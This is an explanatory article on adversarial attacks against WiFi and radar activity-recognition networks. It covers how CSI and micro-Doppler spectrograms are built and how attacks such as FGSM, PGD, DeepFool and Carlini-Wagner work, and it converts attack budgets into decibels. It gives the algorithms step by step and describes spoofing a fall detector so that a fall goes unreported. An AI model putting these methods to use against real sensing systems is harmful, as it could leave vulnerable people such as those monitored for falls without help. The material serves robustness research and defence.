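# Adversarial attacks on WiFi and radar activity recognition, measured in decibels

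## How radio signals become activity labels

Activity recognition assigns a recording of sensor data to one of a fixed list of human activities, such as walking, sitting down or falling. The sensor can be a camera, a wristband, an ordinary WiFi receiver or a small radar. WiFi and radar can be used because a moving body disturbs the radio waves around it, and different movements disturb them in different ways. One common motive is care for older people who live alone. According to *Towards a Robust WiFi-based Fall Detection with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2020), WiFi can detect a fall in any lighting, without anything attached to the body.

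Someone who interferes with the signal can make the neural networks assign the wrong label. *Physical-World Attack towards WiFi-based Behavior Recognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who falls while the WiFi recogniser outputs "sit down", because an attacker is transmitting radio signals designed to produce that label. A fall alarm connected to that recogniser would not sound. In tests with 17 volunteers and four recognition systems, the attack produced a wrong label in over 80% of attempts, and the specific wrong label the attacker wanted in up to 60%.

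### From a WiFi packet to a label

A WiFi signal reaches the receiver directly and also by reflection off walls, furniture and people, and the antenna picks up the sum of all these copies. To decode the data, the receiver has to estimate how the room changed the signal, so each packet contains a training sequence that the receiver knows in advance. *Commodity Wi-Fi-Based Wireless Sensing Advancements over the Past Five Years* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the relation as Y = H × X + N, where X is the transmitted signal, Y the received signal, N the noise and H the channel between the two. The receiver knows X and measures Y, so it can estimate H, and this estimate is called the channel state information (CSI).

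WiFi divides its frequency band into many narrow subcarriers, and the receiver makes a separate estimate for each one. Every estimate is a complex number. Its magnitude is the amplitude (how much the channel weakened the subcarrier) and its angle is the phase (how far the channel shifted the wave). Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, give the value for one subcarrier in one packet as a sum over all the paths through the room:

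$$h = \sum_{\text{paths}} \alpha \, e^{-2\pi j f \tau}$$

Here α is the attenuation along a path, f the frequency of the subcarrier and τ the time the signal takes to arrive. The delay stays the same from packet to packet for reflections off a wall but changes for reflections off a moving arm. At 5 GHz a radio wave is about 6 cm long, so a path that grows by 3 cm goes from reinforcing the rest of the signal to cancelling part of it. Movements of a few centimetres therefore change the CSI.

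When the transmitter and receiver each have several antennas, one packet yields an array of complex numbers, one for each combination of receiving antenna, transmitting antenna and subcarrier. In *SenseFi*, a benchmark of neural networks for WiFi sensing, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare this array to an image and a series of packets to a video. They compare the subcarriers to pixels and the antenna pairs to the red, green and blue channels of a photograph.

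One example is NTU-Fi HAR, a data set from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *EfficientFi* (2022) reports that one TP-Link N750 router transmitted and another received while 20 people ran, walked, fell, boxed, circled their arms and cleaned the floor, 20 times each. The version in SenseFi contains 1,200 recordings, each with 500 packets that cover three antenna pairs and 114 subcarriers per pair. The length of a recording is unclear because *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) gives the sampling rate as 500 packets a second, while *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples* (2026) gives it as about 1,000.

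Suppose the recording is one of the falls. The receiver has estimated the CSI for each packet, and software now prepares it for the network. Most WiFi sensing systems keep only the amplitude, because the raw phase at a single antenna carries random offsets unrelated to the person. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) then smooths the amplitudes over time to remove rapid noise, and normalises each subcarrier by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that differences in power between devices are not mistaken for differences in activity. Its version of the recording has 250 time steps, so the fall becomes a block of 3 × 114 × 250 = 85,500 real numbers.

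The network turns this block into six scores, one per activity, and the activity with the highest score becomes the label. A convolutional network slides small filters across subcarriers and time, as it would across a picture. A recurrent network processes the packets in order and updates a running summary as it goes. On undisturbed recordings, the choice of network makes little difference. Ten of the eleven networks that Yang and colleagues trained on NTU-Fi HAR reached at least 93% accuracy, and the best reached 99.69%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the technology works, because most WiFi sensing systems train and test in the same surroundings with the same people, and many cannot cope with new people or contexts, according to *Towards a Robust WiFi-based Fall Detection with Adversarial Data Augmentation*.

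A network of this kind can only output a label from its list. NTU-Fi HAR has no label for sitting, so a misread fall would have to be labelled as another activity, such as running or cleaning. In *Adversarial Human Activity Recognition Using Wi-Fi CSI*, Ambalkar, Wang and Mao used a different public data set, recorded with a router and a laptop three metres apart. Its seven labels include both "fall" and "sit-down", so a network trained on it could mistake a fall for sitting down, as in the example that opened this section.

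### From a radar echo to a label

A radar sends out its own signal and analyses what comes back. If the reflecting surface is moving towards or away from the radar, the echo returns at a slightly different frequency, which is the Doppler effect. Huan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Radar Human Activity Recognition with an Attention-Based Deep Learning Network*, give the shift as

$$f_D = \frac{2 f_c V}{c}$$

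where f_c is the radar's carrier frequency, V the speed along the line to the radar and c the speed of light. A hand approaching at one metre per second shifts a 6 GHz signal by 40 Hz. The torso, arms and legs of a walking person all move at different speeds, so the echo contains many shifts at once, and the pattern they make together is the person's micro-Doppler signature.

Radars for activity recognition differ in the waveform they transmit. A simple continuous-wave (CW) radar emits a steady tone, so it can measure a person's speed from the Doppler shift but not their distance. A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar can measure both because it emits chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing chirp has risen to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two grows with distance. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*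 (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this gap, called the beat frequency, as 2dS/c for a stationary target at distance d and a chirp whose frequency rises at rate S.

The term "millimetre-wave" refers to the frequency band, roughly 30 to 300 GHz, not the waveform, and many millimetre-wave radars are FMCW radars. A hand movement that shifts a 6 GHz signal by 40 Hz shifts a 60 GHz signal by 400 Hz, which makes finer limb movements easier to separate. These radars can also sweep a wide band, which lets them measure distance more finely.

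An FMCW radar first mixes the echo with the outgoing chirp, which produces a low-frequency signal that is easy to digitise. A Fourier transform then splits this signal into its component frequencies, which sorts the echo by distance into "range bins". Static surfaces reflect far more power than a swinging forearm, so the software has to remove their echoes. Huan and colleagues do this before the data reaches the network, by averaging the signal over time and subtracting the average. Their recognition accuracy was about 3.7% higher than with a conventional filter for moving targets.

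A single Fourier transform over the whole recording would show which speeds occurred but not how they changed over time, and that change distinguishes one activity from another, as *AI-Powered Non-Contact In-Home Gait Monitoring and Activity Recognition System* (2022) explains. Systems therefore usually use the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and transforms each one. The results are placed side by side to form a micro-Doppler spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and speed on the other, where brightness shows the strength of the echo. In the spectrogram of a walking person, the torso appears as a nearly level line, and the limbs swing above and below it with each step.

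Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, used 1,752 FMCW recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. They summed the range bins into one signal over time. They then moved a 64-sample window along that signal in steps of 16 and interpolated the result to 128 points of time by 128 of speed. Each point is a complex number, and they fed its real and imaginary parts to the network as two channels. The input is therefore 32,768 numbers, and it keeps the phase that most WiFi systems discard.

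From here on, WiFi and radar systems look much alike. Many radar researchers treat the spectrogram as a picture and give it to a convolutional network. Huan and colleagues object that it is a sequence of spectra, and their network processes one time window after another. It reached an accuracy close to 96.9% on two data sets. Trinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vision-Inspired Image Quality Assessment for Radar-Based Human Activity Representations* that noise and clutter still limit what a spectrogram can reveal.

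### The vocabulary of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a slight alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, that is calculated to make a classifier mislabel it. Czerkawski and colleagues added a faint pattern to the stored radar spectrogram of a person standing up, and the network labelled the movement as picking up an object. The calculation makes such a pattern effective. When Cao and colleagues compared a random perturbation of WiFi signals with an optimised version of it, the random one did less damage.

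Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute how each input number affects the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the network, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers, or may train a substitute network and hope that examples computed on it also fool the real one (a transfer attack). For their targeted attack, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the recogniser's design but not its trained weights, and called this a grey-box attack. White-box results describe the worst case and are more common in the literature, but few real attackers would have that much information.

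Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label the attacker chose beforehand. NTU-Fi HAR has six labels, so when the true activity is a fall, five labels would satisfy an untargeted attacker and only one would satisfy a targeted attacker. This partly explains the gap between 80% and 60% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, although their two attacks also worked differently.

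The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up with a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, with the label the attacker chose. Studies differ in which inputs they count. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 recordings correctly before an untargeted attack and 40 afterward, all of them from the original 90. The success rate is 60% if all 100 recordings are counted, but 56% if only the 90 originally correct ones are. This gap widens as the classifier's accuracy before the attack (its clean accuracy) falls, so readers need that figure to interpret a success rate.

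The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes adversarial examples against the current network and trains it to label them correctly. The network changes as it trains, so the developer has to keep computing new examples, which makes adversarial training much slower than ordinary training.

### Where an attack enters

A perturbation can enter either pipeline at two points. A digital attack changes the received data once they are numbers in memory. An over-the-air attack reaches the antenna as a radio signal and goes through all the later processing.

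| Stage | WiFi | Radar | Attack that enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | Packets arrive over many paths | Echoes of the radar's own signal arrive | Over-the-air |
| Measurement | Receiver estimates the CSI | Radar mixes echo and chirp, then sorts by distance | |
| Cleaning | Amplitude only, smoothing, normalisation | Subtraction of static clutter | |
| Network input | Antennas × subcarriers × time | Micro-Doppler spectrogram | Digital |
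| Output | One score per activity | One score per activity | |

Digital attacks are mathematically much easier than over-the-air attacks, but their practical requirement is harder to meet. In the NTU-Fi case, the attacker can adjust each of the 85,500 input numbers independently, and nothing distorts the result before it reaches the network. However, the attacker needs access to the device that runs the recogniser, for example through malware. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes inject their perturbations between the CSI and the network, partly because a receiver's gain control and synchronisation make the most damaging over-the-air signal intractable to compute.

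An over-the-air attacker needs no access to the device, only a transmitter within range. The cost is a loss of control. In the notation of Cao and colleagues, a receiver under attack estimates

$$h + h^{\text{Eve}} h^{\delta}$$

in place of the true channel h. The attacker, whom they call Eve, chooses the perturbation h^δ, but it reaches the receiver multiplied by h^Eve, the effect of the attacker's own path through the room and of imperfect timing between the devices. A system that keeps only amplitudes adds a further complication, because the same perturbation can raise or lower the amplitude depending on the phase at which it arrives. Smoothing and normalisation then alter it again. None of this makes the attack impossible. According to *IS WARS*, interference from a different wireless protocol can distort the CSI estimate badly enough to produce a false activity label.

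Gopalakrishnan and Hailes regard the digital result as an upper bound on the disruption an attacker could cause. That is reasonable for perturbations of equal strength at the network's input, but the bound does not apply to an attacker who transmits with more power.

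## Attack algorithms and the decibel budget

Most attacks on activity recognisers use algorithms first developed for photographs. The algorithms need only a list of numbers and a neural network that scores it, so they work on a block of WiFi amplitudes or a radar spectrogram with little change. Some algorithms fix the size of the perturbation in advance and increase the network's error as much as possible within that limit. Others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

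Both kinds rely on the loss, J(θ, x, y), which training also uses. The loss is high when a network with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of an input x. During training, the developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input (written ∇ₓJ), and adjusts the input to raise the loss. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all 85,500 numbers in an NTU-Fi recording.

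### Attacks with a fixed budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's task as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The budget usually limits a norm, which is a measure of size. Under the max norm, no single number in the input may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so the attacker can change one number a lot if the others change little.

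The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM treats the loss as linear near x. It adds ε to each input value if increasing that value raises the loss, and subtracts ε if increasing it lowers the loss. The steepness of the gradient doesn't matter, because the max norm lets each value change by up to ε independently, and the attacker gains nothing by changing a value by less. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step, which makes that label more probable.

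Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these small changes work because they add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. Random changes mostly cancel. With 85,500 inputs and weights of equal magnitude, the aligned step moves the score by 85,500εm, while random steps of the same size typically move it by about √85,500 εm, or 292εm. Real networks are only partly linear, so the true gap will differ, but the calculation shows why a computed perturbation can succeed at a power where random noise does nothing.

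The weakness of FGSM is that the gradient at x is a reliable guide only close to x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested it on 50,000 photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. Even the smallest budget, ε = 2, halved the network's accuracy, but accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε reached 32. Their basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

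$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\}$$

After each step, the clipping operation takes any number that has moved more than ε from its original value and moves it back to the limit. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one pixel level and used 20 steps for a budget of 16. BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, with two additions that Mądry and colleagues made standard. It starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from x itself, and it works with any norm, because a general projection onto S replaces the clipping. For a Euclidean budget, the projection shortens a perturbation that has grown too long and keeps its direction:

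$$\delta \leftarrow \frac{\epsilon \, \delta}{\max(\epsilon, \|\delta\|_2)}$$

Random starts matter because the loss has many separate peaks, and an attack that stops at a low one makes the network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD does. The result makes PGD a sensible default for radio data, but it doesn't guarantee that PGD finds the worst case there, because the images were handwritten digits and small photographs.

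Later variants change how the steps add up. If the gradient swings from side to side between steps, plain iteration wastes much of its movement. Momentum iteration keeps a running total of past gradients, g, and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values stops one steep gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and with μ = 0 the method is the same as BIM. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists it as an iterative extension of FGSM.

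All these methods leave the attacker to choose the step size. A large step keeps jumping over the peak, and a small one may not reach it in the time available. Auto-PGD sets the step automatically. In the form that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use for WiFi data, each iteration first takes an ordinary projected step to a trial point z, and then combines it with the previous movement:

$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi_S\left(\delta^{(t)} + \eta^{(t)} u^{(t)}\right)$$

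$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_S\left(\delta^{(t)} + \beta\,(z^{(t+1)} - \delta^{(t)}) + (1-\beta)(\delta^{(t)} - \delta^{(t-1)})\right)$$

Here Π is the projection, u is the gradient scaled to length 1, η is the step size and β is the weight on the new step. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves η if the loss has not improved enough since the previous checkpoint. It returns the best perturbation from the whole run. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran 100 steps from each of five random starts, so attacking one recording took about 500 gradient computations, while FGSM would need one.

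### Attacks that find the smallest perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turn the problem around. They define the robustness of a classifier at an input x as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its label:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

where k̂(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. For a linear classifier, this has an exact answer. The boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal, which is a straight line in two dimensions, and the shortest way across a straight line is perpendicular to it. The distance to the boundary with class k is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class and moves to the nearest boundary.

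Take an invented classifier with two input features and three activities, and a recording at x = (3, 4):

| Class | Score | Score at (3, 4) | Gap to "fall" | Weights minus those of "fall" | Length of that difference | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 2x₁ + x₂ | 10 | | | | |
| Sit | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 5 | 9 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Walk | −x₁ + 5x₂ − 9 | 8 | 2 | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0.4 |

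The label is "fall", and "sit" has the second-highest score. However, the boundary with "walk" is closer, because the gap between "walk" and "fall" closes five times as fast for each unit of movement. The DeepFool step towards it is the gap divided by the squared length, times the weight difference:

$$r = \frac{2}{25}(-3, 4) = (-0.24,\ 0.32)$$

This moves the input to (2.76, 4.32), where "fall" and "walk" both score 9.84. To break the tie, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2%, to 0.408. The input is then about (2.755, 4.326), and "walk" leads by 0.04. The original input has length 5, so a change of about 8% was enough to put "walk" ahead.

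A neural network's decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step above with gradients in place of weights, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Each step aims for the boundary that is nearest under the linear approximation, so DeepFool may miss the smallest perturbation that fools the network and gives only an upper bound on its size.

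In the two-feature example, FGSM needs a perturbation of length 0.404 to reach the boundary, and DeepFool needs 0.4. The difference is much larger on real networks. On GoogLeNet, a network for photographs, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length, and FGSM needed 4.7%. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because it fits a separate length to each image, while the FGSM figure comes from a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of images.

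The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small perturbation, but it turns the condition about the label into a penalty. The untargeted Euclidean version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq y} Z_k(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\right)$$

where Z_k is the network's score for class k before it converts the scores to probabilities. As long as the correct class leads, the second term is positive and the optimiser can reduce it by closing the gap. Once another class leads by the margin κ, the term stops falling, and the only way to reduce the total further is to shrink δ. With κ = 0, the perturbation ends up just at the boundary, and a larger κ produces a mistake that the network makes more confidently. For a targeted attack, the gap runs from the highest-scoring other class to the chosen one.

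If the constant c is too small, the penalty for keeping the original label is too weak, so the optimisation leaves the input almost unchanged and the attack fails. A value that is too large fools the network but makes the perturbation larger than necessary. The attacker repeats the optimisation with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. This repetition makes penalty methods slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed an earlier penalty method at more than 50 seconds for a single small photograph, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. The earlier method's perturbations were also slightly larger.

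### How the two kinds of attack are related

If the smallest fooling perturbation for a recording has length Δ, a perfect attack with budget e succeeds on that recording exactly when Δ is no larger than e. The success rate over N recordings is therefore

$$\text{success}(e) = \frac{\text{number of recordings with } \Delta_i \leq e}{N}$$

Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool the classifier on five recordings are 0.5%, 2%, 8%, 15% and 40% of the recording's length. A budget of 1% then gives a success rate of 20%, a budget of 10% gives 60%, and a budget of 56% gives 100%. The median Δ, here 8%, is the budget at which the success rate passes one half. After running a minimal-perturbation attack on every recording, one can draw the whole curve of success rate against budget without running a fixed-budget attack.

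The equation holds only if both sides use the same norm and the same rule for recordings that the classifier already mislabels. If the study counts those recordings as successes, their Δ is zero. The equation also assumes a perfect attack. Real algorithms miss some perturbations that would succeed, so the success rates they produce are lower bounds, just as DeepFool's lengths are upper bounds.

The equation can help detect weak attacks. A perfect attack's success rate never falls as the budget grows, and it reaches 100% once the budget is large enough to turn any input into an example of another class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some data sets FGSM failed to fool the network on some inputs, even with a very large ε. A success curve that levels off early may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a robust classifier.

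In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), Sadeghi and Larsson converted a one-step attack into a minimal-perturbation attack. For each wrong class, their algorithm computes one gradient, scales it to length 1 and searches for the shortest multiple of it that changes the label. It does this by repeatedly halving an interval of lengths, trying shorter perturbations if the midpoint changes the label and longer ones if it doesn't. It then keeps the class that needed the shortest perturbation. The halving assumes that a perturbation that works at one length also works at every greater length, which is usually a reasonable approximation but can fail when decision boundaries curve.

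### Budgets in decibels

Radio engineers express power ratios in decibels, and the same scale can describe an attack's budget. The perturbation SNR compares the power of the input with the power of the perturbation:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

Many papers give the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) instead, which is the same figure with the sign reversed. Solving for the relative norm, the length of the perturbation as a share of the length of the input, gives

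$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2} = 10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$$

| Perturbation SNR | PSR | Relative norm | Relative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | −40 dB | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20 dB | −20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 32% | 10% |
| 5 dB | −5 dB | 56% | 32% |

The steps between these budgets are uneven. Going from 40 to 20 dB makes the perturbation ten times as long, while going from 10 to 5 dB makes it 1.8 times as long. At 5 dB, the perturbation has almost a third of the input's power, which few people would call small. The perturbation in the worked DeepFool example is at 21.8 dB, so an attacker could fool that classifier on that input with a 20 dB budget but not with a 40 dB budget.

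Studies that use FGSM often report only the step ε. FGSM changes each of the n input numbers by ε, so its perturbation has length ε√n. Inputs scaled to zero mean and unit variance have length of about √n, so the relative norm is about ε for any input size. A step of 0.1 is then 20 dB and a step of 0.05 is 26 dB. BIM and PGD with the same ε may change some numbers by less than ε, so for them these figures describe the strongest possible perturbation.

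Converting ε to decibels depends on how the inputs were scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a network on 87% of small photographs with a step of ε = 0.1, but their preprocessing left the data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the mean was zero, the budget was 14 dB rather than the 20 dB that unit variance would give. Even when a whole data set has unit variance, individual recordings differ in power, so the same ε is a stronger attack on a recording with less power. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes avoid this by fixing the decibel figure and computing a separate limit for each recording from its norm.

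Spectrograms scaled to lie between 0 and 1 are harder to place. For these, the budget in decibels is

$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of } x^2}}{\epsilon}$$

and the mean square depends on how bright the image is. If it is 0.25, a step of 0.1 is 14 dB. If the image is mostly black, with a mean square of 0.01, the same step is 0 dB, and the perturbation has as much power as the spectrogram itself. Something similar happened in the DeepFool experiments on handwritten digits, which are also mostly black: FGSM fooled one network on 90% of them only with perturbations as long, on average, as the images. Clipping complicates matters further, because a black pixel cannot go below 0 and part of the intended perturbation disappears. A study that gives ε for such images without their mean square therefore has no definite place on the decibel scale.

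Measuring in decibels also puts FGSM at a slight disadvantage. A decibel budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the best single step under that limit follows the gradient, not the sign of the gradient that FGSM uses. If the gradient's values were normally distributed, the sign version would need about 2 dB more power for the same effect on a linear score. The names are not used consistently, so readers have to check which version a study used. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents widely used attack software, gives the formula for FGSM without the sign.

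### Perturbation, signal and noise

The abbreviation SNR usually means something else in radio engineering: the power of the signal relative to the natural noise at the receiver. This channel SNR describes the quality of the reception and has nothing to do with the attacker. Sadeghi and Larsson connect the two by way of the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which compares the perturbation with the noise:

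$$\text{PNR} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR}_{\text{channel}} \quad \text{(all in dB)}$$

The equation holds because multiplying the ratio of perturbation power to signal power by the ratio of signal power to noise power gives the ratio of perturbation power to noise power. With a channel SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation at −10 dB PSR is exactly as strong as the noise. With a channel SNR of 30 dB, the same perturbation is 20 dB above the noise, or 100 times its power. The SNR in this equation is the channel SNR, whereas Gopalakrishnan and Hailes mean the perturbation SNR when they write PSR = −SNR. Substituting their formula into the equation above would give the false result that every perturbation is as strong as the noise.

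Sadeghi and Larsson used the PNR to judge how noticeable an attack is, calling a perturbation roughly imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. This criterion replaces the test used for photographs, which is whether a human can see the change. Their classifier took 256 numbers as input and assigned a radio signal to one of 11 modulations, the schemes by which transmitters encode data. At all three channel SNRs they plotted, white-box perturbations with about the same power as the noise could make every label wrong. They added the perturbations to the classifier's input, with perfect timing and full knowledge of each signal.

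A noisier channel can also make the same attack more effective. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, attacked networks that identify individual transmitters from small imperfections in their hardware. They held the PSR at −40 dB and added artificial noise to vary the channel SNR. FGSM succeeded against one recurrent network in 39.6% of cases at 50 dB and in 87.7% at 32 dB. By the equation, the perturbation was 10 dB above the noise in the first case and 8 dB below it in the second. The noise probably moved inputs closer to a decision boundary, so a smaller shift was enough to change the label. It probably didn't cause the increase by itself, because random noise of similar power rarely changed a label in another of their tests. Two attacks with the same budget are therefore comparable only if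 the data are about equally noisy.

### Why a budget does not carry over to another task

In December 2025, the same group reported success with far smaller perturbations in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a convolutional network to tell apart ten transmitters that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard, and added white-box perturbations to the stored spectrograms. At −54 dB PSR, which limits the perturbation's norm to 0.2% of the input's, FGSM caused the network to mislabel 87.2% of packets and PGD 96.2%. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect.

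In the benchmark by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, the average success rate on NTU-Fi recordings of WiFi activity was only 3% with a budget of 40 dB, which allows 25 times as much power. The contrast is likely because hardware imperfections alter a transmission only slightly, so a network that identifies transmitters must react to very small differences. An activity changes the measured channel much more, so a network can separate two activities without being as sensitive.

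However, the task cannot be the whole explanation. In their 2023 experiments, Ma and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that did the same job with the same ten-device design, and needed −40 dB to reach 92.7% success with FGSM and 94.6% with PGD. The later network had more layers, and its training data included 36,000 packets per device instead of about 1,000. The perturbations needed for similar success against the two networks differed by around 14 dB, but the experiments do not separate the effects of the network and the data.

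The attacker's aim matters even more. When Ma and colleagues tried to make the 2025 network attribute every packet to one chosen transmitter, PGD succeeded for 21.3% of packets at −30 dB and 71.6% at −25 dB. It reached about 98.9% only at −5 dB, nearly 50 dB above the perturbation that produced 96.2% in the untargeted attack. In the untargeted results, an accuracy of 5.2% at −30 dB implies a success rate of 94.8%, slightly below the rate at −54 dB, although a perfect attack could not do worse on the same inputs when allowed a larger perturbation. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with WiFi.

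### Decibels on features and decibels of radio power

Software between the antenna and the network removes some parts of the signal and amplifies others, which changes the ratio between signal and perturbation. A 20 dB ratio at the network's input therefore does not mean that an attacker needs a hundredth of the transmitter's power.

Subtracting the static part of the signal usually changes the decibel figure the most. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the direct path and the reflections from walls are together 20 dB stronger than the echo from a person's body, so the body contributes 1 of the 101 units of total power. The software subtracts the static part, and the network receives only the echo. A perturbation with a power of 0.01 units is then 20 dB below the signal in the feature space, meaning the numbers that enter the network, but about 40 dB below the total radio power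 at the antenna.

The error can also go the other way. If a study measures its budget against the unprocessed signal in this example, a 20 dB budget allows a perturbation with a power of 1.01 units. That is as strong as the body's echo, so once the software subtracts the static part, the network receives a perturbation at about 0 dB. Two studies that both report 20 dB could therefore differ by a factor of 100 in the perturbation power that reaches the network. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes chose the Euclidean norm because it corresponds to signal energy. It does for complex CSI, but the squared norm of a normalised amplitude measures how far the recording departs from the average, not its energy.

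In principle, someone could undo the subtraction if the study reported the strength of the static part. Other processing steps, such as normalisation, have no single conversion factor. If one WiFi subcarrier varies ten times as much as another, the same change in normalised value represents ten times as large a change in its original amplitude, or 100 times in power. The radio equivalent of a perturbation therefore depends on which subcarriers it uses. In a logarithmic spectrogram where brightness from 0 to 1 represents echoes from −40 to 0 dB, a step of 0.1 multiplies or divides the power of each echo by 2.5, so the change in power is large where the echo is strong and tiny where it is weak.

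Some signals have no feature-space equivalent. For example, interference that adds the same constant to every radar sample disappears when the software subtracts the average over time, however strong it was at the antenna. An attacker who transmits must also distinguish transmitted power from received power. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) sets the budget at the attacker's transmitter, before the path to the receiver weakens the perturbation.

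## First radar tests on a Doppler sensor and a gesture radar

Two early studies applied these algorithms to radar. The first attacked a cheap motion sensor whose output is a single series of numbers over time, and the second attacked a radar whose output resembles a short video. Both teams changed stored data, so all of their attacks are digital.

### A motion sensor for patients

In 2020, Yang, Zhao and Yan attacked a system that monitors patients in hospital rooms (*Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*). The system distinguishes four states: walking in the room, lying on the bed, turning on the bed, and no vital signs. They warn that the network could label a patient without vital signs as "lying on bed", and nobody would come to help. But they made their "no vital signs" recordings in an empty room.

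The Doppler tests reused recordings from *Non-invasive Human Activity Monitoring using a Low-cost Doppler Sensor* (Zhao, Yu and Ashe, 2015), made with a system sensitive enough to detect breathing. The 42 trials, each 1,200 samples long, were split equally between training and testing. A 256-sample window moved along each trial. The reported totals imply that it moved one sample at a time, giving 945 windows per trial and 19,845 in each half. The test set is smaller than this number suggests, because neighbouring windows share 255 of their 256 samples and all the windows come from 21 recordings.

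The length of a window in seconds is uncertain. *Occupancy Sensing and Activity Recognition with Cameras and Wireless Sensors*, a public data set from a 5.8 GHz Doppler sensor, also has 42 trials, each two minutes long, although some of its activities differ. If the trials in the attack study were also two minutes long, the sensor produced 10 samples a second and a window covers 25.6 seconds, enough for several breaths.

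The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Without an attack, it labelled 92.2% of the test windows correctly. With one label per trial, chosen by a vote across the trial's windows, it got 20 of the 21 trials right.

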